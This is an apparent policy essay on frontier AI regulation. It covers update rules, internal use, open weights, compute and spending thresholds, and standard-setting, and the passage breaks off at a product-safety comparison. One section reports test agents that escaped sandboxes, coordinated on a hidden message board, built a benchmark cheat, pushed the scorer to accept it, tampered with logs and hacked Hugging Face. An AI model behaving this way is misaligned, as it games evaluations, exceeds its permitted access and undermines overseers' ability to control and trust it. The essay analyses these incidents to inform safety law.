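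A definition that considers each update separately can miss large changes that build up through frequent updates. If a developer updates its model every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, and each update adds one point to the model's score on a test of virology knowledge, no single update would seem significant, but the score would rise by 17 points in a year. Treating every update as substantial would be no better, because an eight-week trial of the first version would end after the developer had replaced it twice, and a company that found a safety flaw would have to wait for permission to fix it.

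A better rule would measure the total change since the last full assessment. Anthropic once used such a rule. The October 2024 version of its safety framework called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A statute could adopt this approach with its own limits and exempt updates that only tighten safeguards. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same company as part of one model's life, and the duty to assess and reduce risks continues throughout, so it matters less whether a given update counts as a release.

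### The attack on Hugging Face and internal use

A duty that began at release would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models. They had not yet been deployed, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define the term, and the EU Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at the company, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents coordinated the hack on an unauthorised shared message board.

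Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives more detail in a summary with the same title. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every task in ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises OpenAI was using. They then spent days working together on how to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

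The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that most of the agents involved seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. This difference matters for designing safeguards, because locking away the answers would not have removed the second motive. METR's investigation was short and depended on access that OpenAI chose to give, so its account of motives is less certain than its account of events.

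Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

Some existing rules cover models used inside the company. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. The federal FRONTIER Act also requires a summary of those risks every three months and makes developers report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, whether or not they have released the model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally count such incidents only if they cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed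 some of the categories to require such harm. The federal wording is better for early warning because it also covers a model that escapes without hurting anyone.

All of this mostly produces paperwork, much of it after the event. The SAFE AI Act would do more by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate for roughly this in September. When Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the bill's outline, she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

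Even so, a test before internal deployment might not have prevented the attack, because the agents attacked during a test. If the law only requires a company to evaluate a model before its staff can use it, the evaluation is unregulated. That evaluation may be the most dangerous thing anyone has yet done with the model, because testers give it hard tasks, often with the safeguards off. A rule aimed at this kind of accident has to require that tests run with no live internet connection, no shared channel between agents, and someone watching who can shut the whole thing down. The rule would have to apply from the point in training when the model can act on a computer.

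Developers have a serious objection to regulating internal use, which is that they find a model's faults largely by using it and would find them later if their engineers had to wait for official approval to try it. A model used by a few thousand employees also endangers outsiders less than one that anyone can use. But those employees may give the model access to the company's source code, passwords and the weights of other models. A rule that applies only at release also gives a company a reason to keep its strongest model internal, where the public can't see it and the company can use it to build the next one.

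That last possibility is why some bills now address the speed of development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. They worry that models which do AI research will help build better models, which will do more of the research, until people can no longer check the work. The mildest response so far is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would impose no restrictions. It would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of their development work AI completes without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

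The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues quote both provisions and think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips and hours, but a company that trains more efficiently will progress faster within the same limit. Limits on capability address the actual worry, but they need a reliable scale of capability, which nobody has. Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the restrictions would begin in September 2028.

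Release standards usually restrict when customers get a model, but SB 27, a California bill from early December 2026, would instead delay one of the developer's own uses of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, describe two mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27*. The largest developers could use only a set share of their computing power for frontier research and development. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, they could train it, test it, use it for safety work and serve it to customers, but could not use it to automate their own AI research. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of this delay. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

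The effect of SB 27 would depend heavily on how the state defines a change to the weights. If every small update restarted the waiting period, a developer that retrained its model weekly might never be allowed to use it for research. If small updates did not count, the developer could avoid a new waiting period by making a large change in small steps.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations. It attributed the attacks to the Chinese state, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Anthropic could not have banned the accounts or warned the victims if the attackers had been running downloaded model weights on their own machines.

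The main reason to hold open weights to a stricter standard is that a developer cannot recall them after release. If testing misses a problem in a hosted model, the developer can correct the mistake once somebody notices it, but it cannot do so for every downloaded copy of an open model. Tests of open models therefore have to anticipate years of use with tools and training methods that do not exist yet. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could at least shut its agents down once it knew about them, but no one could have shut down every downloaded copy of an equally capable open model.

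Defenders of open weights answer that regulators should judge only the risk a model adds, usually called marginal risk. In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that a claim of danger should say how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other existing tools, and how well present defences would cope. If criminals can already download a model just as good at hacking, blocking the next one doesn't hinder them, but it does hinder scientists who need to look inside a model, hospitals that want to keep patients' records on their own computers, and companies that would rather not depend on a rival's service.

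OpenAI applied this reasoning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, assuming an attacker would do the same. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level, and it added only slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights. The test was a good one, and a statute could require it, but the comparison with existing open models is more troubling as a general rule.

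But each release changes the baseline for the next. If a rule lets a model help novices with a dangerous task by two percentage points more than the best open model already does, ten lawful releases could raise novices' success rate by twenty points. The least careful developer also sets the standard, because every other developer can cite its model as the baseline. The gap between open and closed models is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

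The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. It excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that another AI model gives the same ones. But the bill's main definition covers help with weapons only when that help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available. If Congress means to set the baseline at what people could do without AI, it should say so in both provisions.

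A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Marginal risk is better considered later, when deciding whether blocking the model would do enough good to justify losing its benefits. A regulator could then acknowledge that a model is dangerous even if blocking it would be pointless, and the people responsible for defences would at least know what to prepare for.

Technical safeguards may also make some open releases safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with little loss of other abilities. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the researchers tested only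 models of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. A law that judged open models by how well they withstand tampering would give developers a reason to improve such methods. The law could also let a developer offer a hosted version for several months before publishing the weights, so that the second assessment could draw on experience with real users.

### Computing power, revenue and spending

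Lawmakers like computing power as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those active parameters.

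Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, which is just above the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁴, operations. That is about 1/37 of the American threshold and also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

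A small model can stay below a computing-power threshold even if it learned from a model above it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its large R1 model. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for a model's original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the computing power used to train a larger model it learned from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

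More efficient training also weakens the threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must consider efficiency when it reviews the threshold, but it can only raise it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

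The FRONTIER Act combines computing power with revenue and spending to create three tiers. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report by the time of deployment; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework, yearly outside audit, registration, quarterly summaries of internal risks |
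| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

The spending test for the middle tier amounts to about $333 million a year, which excludes nearly every start-up. The revenue test has a stranger effect, because a company must meet both tests to enter the tier. A laboratory that spends $12 billion over three years and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. This could happen in practice. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said at its launch in 2024 that it would release no product until it had built a superintelligence. Rules on internal use should cover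 this kind of developer in particular.

SB 53 has a similar gap, since its framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Ball's draft avoids the problem by counting only spending. SB 27 also avoids it, covering any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

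### Covering dangerous models or large developers

An alternative is to cover models according to what they can do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A capability threshold would cover a distilled model that is good at designing pathogens, but not an enormous model that is only good at translation.

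But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. If the answer depends on the developer's own tests, a developer that would rather not be covered has a reason to test badly or not at all. A university that trains a small model would also want to know whether it is covered before it starts. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is covered, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or reach justify it, but officials must first notice the model.

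Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would base coverage on the developer, with yearly spending on research or computing power as a possible trigger. They point to risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems. Spending is also harder to adjust than a single training run, which a company can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold has a small flaw, though. It counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could move into the next tier by spending more on either.

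Developer-based coverage works well for internal use, where the danger comes from what a company does over months with several unreleased models. It also reaches a large company's small models if the law covers everything the company trains. The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover everything, because its framework duty applies only to frontier models. OpenAI or Google could release the 30-billion-parameter model in the example without mentioning it in a transparency report, however much it had learned from a larger one.

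A spending threshold cannot cover a small company with a dangerous model. To close this gap, a legislature could require a short, standard screening test for any general-purpose model above a much lower compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and apply the full release standard only to models that showed a dangerous ability. The 30-billion-parameter model would have to take the test. Many harmless models would too, and whether that burden is tolerable depends on keeping the test cheap, since some of the developers will be university laboratories and start-ups with no safety staff.

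## Who writes the standard and how strict it is

Laws and proposals differ in who decides how safe a covered developer's models must be. The state laws leave that decision to the developer and require it to follow what it has written. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official prescribe what a developer's framework must cover, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government decide how safe the models must be.

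### Frameworks that developers write

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework, which explains where it sets its danger thresholds, how it tests whether a model has crossed them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses the results when deciding on a release. The framework also covers security, outside assessors, internal use and emergencies. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

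A developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, but not if it chooses a lax threshold. Bennett (2025) noted in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, written for legislators, that a draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Under that draft, a developer could release a model that it believed posed a catastrophic risk, provided it published its reasoning.

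California chose this design on purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, based its recommendations on the principle "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain that under SB 53 companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and officials check their claims. The disclosures should also give later legislators better evidence about the risks than was available in 2024.

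In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both states also require large developers to keep ownership and business details on file with the state. Illinois SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted among the state laws enacted by October, also requires independent audits but leaves companies to design their own tests.

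### Whether a company can lower its own bar

Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that raises novices' scores in a biological weapons trial by more than 25%, and its new model raises them by 40%. Instead of adding safeguards, the company could raise the limit to 50% on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework with its reasons for the change on 31 March.

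A state lawyer might argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes the new one, and the statute allows that reading. But that reading would delay the release only for as long as the company takes to update a web page.

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not require the company to keep the commitment. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so it would still be following the framework if it relaxed them for that reason.

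The objection is right about the law, but publication still has some effect. Employees, customers and journalists can read the justification, and a company that weakened its limit the day before a release would struggle to write a convincing one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls "mere transparency" insufficient. That seems correct for this problem, because embarrassment will not stop a company that thinks it is about to lose its lead.

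Banning all reductions would be a mistake, because some thresholds turn out to be badly designed and a company that could never relax its framework would promise as little as possible in the first version. It would be better to let a weaker limit take effect only 60 days after publication, and never apply it to a model that the company had already tested under the old limit. The company could then still correct its mistakes, but it could not weaken a limit just to release a particular model.

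### Compliance so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

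If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have complied. Nobody would have had to decide whether the model was safe.

It is too early to say whether the duty to follow a framework changes what companies do. California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the attorney general's November suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good argument for requiring more detail.

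### Federal minimums for frameworks

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them. The Under Secretary would issue these requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, so they would have about six months to apply the requirements.

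The bill lists what a framework has to explain:

- how the developer draws on widely accepted practices for reducing risk
- which thresholds it uses to identify a dangerous ability, and how it tests for one
- how it reviews the results before deploying a model or using it internally
- how outside parties assess the risk and the safeguards
- how it protects the weights, responds to incidents and updates the framework
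- how it makes sure that its own staff follow the framework

The list closely resembles the one in California's SB 53, but it omits SB 53's requirement that a developer describe the safeguards it applies after its tests reveal a danger. Two items on the federal list still refer to "such mitigation" as if that requirement were there. The bill defines a framework as a set of protocols for mitigating risk as well as assessing it, so the Under Secretary could probably add the requirement by regulation.

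It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could set numerical thresholds, for instance by ruling that no framework may allow an uplift above 25%. The bill would then impose a government standard. But the text refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as narrow, so a company that sued over a federal limit would have a decent case.

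According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version of late 2026 still has a regulator in the Commerce Department, private verification organisations and a power to block dangerous models. They judge that it contains no binding federal safety standards, which fits a bill that regulates what a framework covers but lets the company choose the level of safety. The larger change is that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Under the revised version, a state could set its own limit on uplift.

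### Standards that the government writes

Under the SAFE AI Act, a company could no longer satisfy the law by following a document it wrote itself. The sponsors present the government's standards as a minimum. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Celeste Maloy says it would give companies clear rules and an outside check on their work.

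*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level. The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require sealed rooms and protective suits for work with Ebola regardless of what a laboratory's director thinks of the risk.

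The comparison is useful, but it makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. Ebola is about as dangerous this year as last year, so its level can stay the same, but a model's danger changes when its developer connects it to new tools or somebody finds a way around its refusals. The proposal would have agencies publish the levels for models within six months, and they would have to start revising them almost at once.

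A government can also weaken its standard, but American law makes that harder than it is for a company to revise its own. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its decision, and a court can reject a poor explanation. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not given adequate reasons. No court reviews the quality of the justification that a company publishes under SB 53. The same procedure also slows down an agency that wants to tighten a standard.

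So far, politics has favoured frameworks that developers write themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills in California, New York and Michigan moved away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS found that by June 2026 states had enacted the modest approaches that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills had failed. A standard written by the federal government would break with that pattern.

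### SB 1047 and unreasonable risk

Whoever writes the standard must also choose what it requires. It could require a procedure, such as testing a model and having an independent team review the results, or a specific safeguard, such as a program that blocks questions about pathogens. It could also set a limit on risk, require reasonable care, or require that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers.

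SB 1047 combined several of these. According to Bennett, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, which is a procedure, and to build in the ability to shut a model down, which is a specified safeguard. It would also have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

American courts have long experience with the word "unreasonable". In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, a careful person takes the precaution when

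B < P × L.

If the precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and a jury may consider some risks unreasonable no matter how much it would cost to avoid them. Before release, a developer would have to guess how a jury might judge its decision after a disaster.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill ignored small models and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one. He wanted a law that was based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and could keep pace with the technology. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe consequences.

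His demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, when most of the worrying results came from laboratory tests, but it's weaker after the summer of 2026. The demand for adaptability supports SB 1047's central test, because what counts as unreasonable can change as cheaper safeguards appear, without any amendment to the statute.

### Benefits that outweigh risks

The FRONTIER Act's standard gives more weight to a model's benefits. The July text defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess the largest developers would apply this standard. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified did not meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

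The standard is a benchmark for an assessor's opinion and does not itself ban release. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a model is stopped through an emergency order, which requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A model that fails the benchmark could therefore stay on the market.

Still, the benchmark would require both sides to quantify their beliefs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), writing on the lessons of the SB 1047 veto, asked opponents of regulation how severe and likely they expected the harms to be, and supporters how much they would burden development. An assessor would need to answer both questions to weigh benefits against risks.

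### One model under five standards

Suppose a hosted model's medical advice prevents 2,000 deaths a year. The model also slightly helps people trying to make a biological weapon, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. That help causes an expected 100 deaths a year.

The developer could add a filter for $3 million a year. It would halve the extra chance of an attack, saving 50 expected lives, but would also block some legitimate medical questions, leading to 10 deaths. The filter would save a net 40 lives, at $75,000 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses road safety measures.

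The table shows how the model would fare, assuming that the developer has tested it properly and that no other cheap precaution exists.

| Requirement | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: test the model, review the results and record the decision | Pass | Pass |
| Specified safeguard: run a filter for biological weapons | Fail | Pass |
| Risk limit: add no more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of such an attack | Fail, by a factor of 10 | Fail, by a factor of 5 |
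| Reasonable care: take precautions that are worth their cost | Fail | Pass |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Pass, 2,000 lives to 100 | Pass, 1,990 lives to 50 |

The procedure's result doesn't depend on what the model does, so a model a hundred times more dangerous would also pass. Requiring the filter works well here because somebody knew in advance that it would help. If attackers learned to get past the filter, the model would still comply with the requirement.

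The risk limit blocks the model even with the filter, giving up 1,990 lives a year to save an expected 50. Supporters of the limit can defend this in two ways. First, a million deaths in one attack could also bring down hospitals, governments and much of the economy, so counting expected deaths understates the loss. Second, the 1-in-10,000 figure is a guess. Without the filter, the risks outweigh the benefits if the true chance is more than 20 times higher, and nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack that precisely.

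The benefit test passes the model without the filter, even though the filter is clearly worth adding. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test lets its developer leave in place. If a model saved 2,000 lives a year, its developer could keep adding risk until the yearly chance of a million deaths reached 1 in 500.

Whether the new model passes also depends on what it is compared with. If last year's model already prevents 1,950 of the 2,000 deaths and stays available, the new one saves only 50 more lives and fails, with or without the filter. The FRONTIER Act refers to a model's "anticipated benefits" without specifying a baseline, so a developer would naturally count all 2,000.

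Giving an attacker slight help might not count as a catastrophic risk under the bill. The bill's definition covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm, and a court could decide that a small contribution to someone else's attack is not material. Drafters who care about small increases in the chance of an enormous disaster should define the risk by that increase, not by how much the model contributes to the attack.

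Reasonable care gives the most sensible result in this example, since it requires the filter and then lets people use the model. But this standard depends on which precautions are available, so if no filter existed, a developer could argue that it had done everything reasonable, however high the risk. SB 1047's wording would have worked better in that case, because it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk as well as releasing one carelessly.

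British safety regulators have combined a limit with a duty of care for decades. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit. Below that level, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the Executive considers a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable.

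The figure of 50 deaths happens to be close to the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, though the guidance deals with industrial sites, whose failures engineers understand much better than those of AI models. An AI law could borrow the structure without the number. It would set an absolute limit for the worst risks, require every precaution that is worth its cost for risks below that limit, and consider benefits when deciding which precautions are worth their cost. A separate problem, and probably the hardest, is whether any test could show that a model is under the limit.

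### Broad principles and precise rules

Any of these standards can be written as a broad principle or a precise rule. A principle might require a developer to take adequate measures against biological misuse, while a rule might specify the trial, the number of participants and the highest acceptable score.

Jonas Schuett and co-authors compare precise rules with broad principles in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A company can tell in advance whether it complies with a precise rule, and a regulator can enforce the rule cheaply. But the rule can go out of date, and it encourages companies to follow its wording rather than its purpose. A principle adapts better and suits a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would make a model safer. It also leaves companies less certain of their duties and costs more to enforce, because officials must judge each case.

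"From Principles to Rules" recommends that regulation start with principles and probably become more specific over time, because the risks of frontier models are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to invent better ones. Under those conditions, an early rule is likely to lock in a bad test. A legislature in 2023 might well have required a written virology exam, with a limit set below a human expert's score. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was scoring about twice as high as expert virologists on a demanding exam of that type. Every leading model would have exceeded the limit, and the exam would not have shown which ones could help someone in a laboratory.

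Schuett and his co-authors make their recommendation on two conditions, which the state laws only partly meet. They want regulators to oversee closely how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to build up expertise urgently. Oversight matters because a principle that only the regulated company interprets is hard to distinguish from a voluntary promise. SB 53 has the broad language but gives no agency the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough. New York comes closer, with a new office in its financial regulator that can make rules.

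The right level of detail also varies by requirement. A legislature does not need more research to require that hacking tests run without a live internet connection, or that a developer report an escaped model within 72 hours. A fixed limit on acceptable uplift would be much harder to defend, because experts still disagree about how a score in a planning exercise translates into a real attack. For uplift, it makes more sense to impose a broad duty and give an official the power to question the company's answer.

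Waiting for practice to mature is also risky, because practices mature fastest when they demand little of developers. Developers have agreed on publishing frameworks and testing for biological risks, and an agency could make both mandatory with little resistance. But developers have not agreed on holding a finished model back for months. A regulator that only writes down what most companies already do will never require that, so it has to write rules for the most burdensome precautions before companies adopt them.

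## Product safety law as a model

Under European Union product safety law, politicians decide in broad terms how safe a product must be, committees of engineers turn that into tests and measurements, and in most cases the maker checks its own product against them. The EU's AI Act uses only some parts of this method for frontier models.

### A toy train in Europe

European governments adopted the method in 1985 because agreeing on technical details in legislation had taken years for each product. It now covers goods including lifts, machinery, medical devices and toys. The rules for toys apply, for example, to a company that makes wooden trains for two-year-olds.

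Legislation first sets broad rules, which lawyers call essential requirements. Under the Toy Safety Directive, for example, the parts of a toy for children under three must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. This rule contains no measurements, so legislators do not have to amend it when somebody invents a better test.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), a private body made up of national standards organisations, supplies the measurements at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under its toy standard, a tester pulls on each wheel of the train for ten seconds with a force of 90 newtons, about the weight of a 9-kilogram object. If the wheel comes off and fits inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, the train fails. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, which makes it a "harmonised" standard.

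The company does not have to follow the standard, but if it does, it gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must assume that the train meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that uses its own test instead gets no such presumption and has to prove that the train is safe.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. If harmonised standards cover all of the train's hazards, the company can do this itself. It tests the train, keeps a file of the results for ten years, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. No official sees the file before the train goes on sale. If the train has a feature that the standards don't cover, the company must send a sample to a notified body, a private testing organisation authorised by a national government.

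Once the train is in the shops, market surveillance begins. Inspectors buy trains or stop them at customs, repeat the tests and ask for the file. They can order the company to stop selling the train or to recall it from customers, and the EU's Safety Gate alert system passes the warning to other countries. Authorities sent 4,137 alerts through it in 2024, a record at the time. Enforcement is evidently active, but many unsafe products still reach the shops.

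### American cars and treadmills

A European carmaker needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it, while an American one certifies its own vehicles. The US government writes the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them without approving vehicles in advance. In one test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the head injury score measured with a dummy must not exceed 700. NHTSA buys cars from dealers and repeats such tests. A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the affected cars free of charge.

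Many other consumer products have no mandatory federal standard, and their makers' main duty is to report hazards. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect.

A duty to report hazards takes little work to set up because nobody has to design a test, but the company decides when it knows enough to report. The exercise company Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people underneath it. By the time it told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets and objects being pulled under, including one of a child's death. Peloton at first rejected the agency's public warning, but it agreed to a recall in May 2021 and later paid a penalty of about $19 million.

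### When makers can certify themselves

Self-certification suits the wooden train because anyone can check whether a wheel is loose. The test is also settled. Two laboratories that pull on the same wheel will nearly always get the same result, and a wheel that stays on is unlikely to choke a child. If the manufacturer still sells an unsafe train, it can recall it.

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata fully met only the last of these conditions. Their propellant broke down over years of heat and humidity, so a new airbag could pass its tests and still explode a decade later, firing metal fragments at the driver. Takata also admitted in 2017 that it had given carmakers false test data. The airbags killed more than two dozen people in the United States. But carmakers could trace owners through vehicle registrations, and they recalled about 67 million of the airbags there.

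Recalls work less well when nobody knows who owns the product. For cheap goods, they mostly remove unsold stock from stores. The CPSC reported in 2017 that consumers had returned or repaired only about 6% of the recalled products they owned.

### The PIP breast implants

For riskier products, EU law requires a notified body to check the maker's work. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. PIP then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

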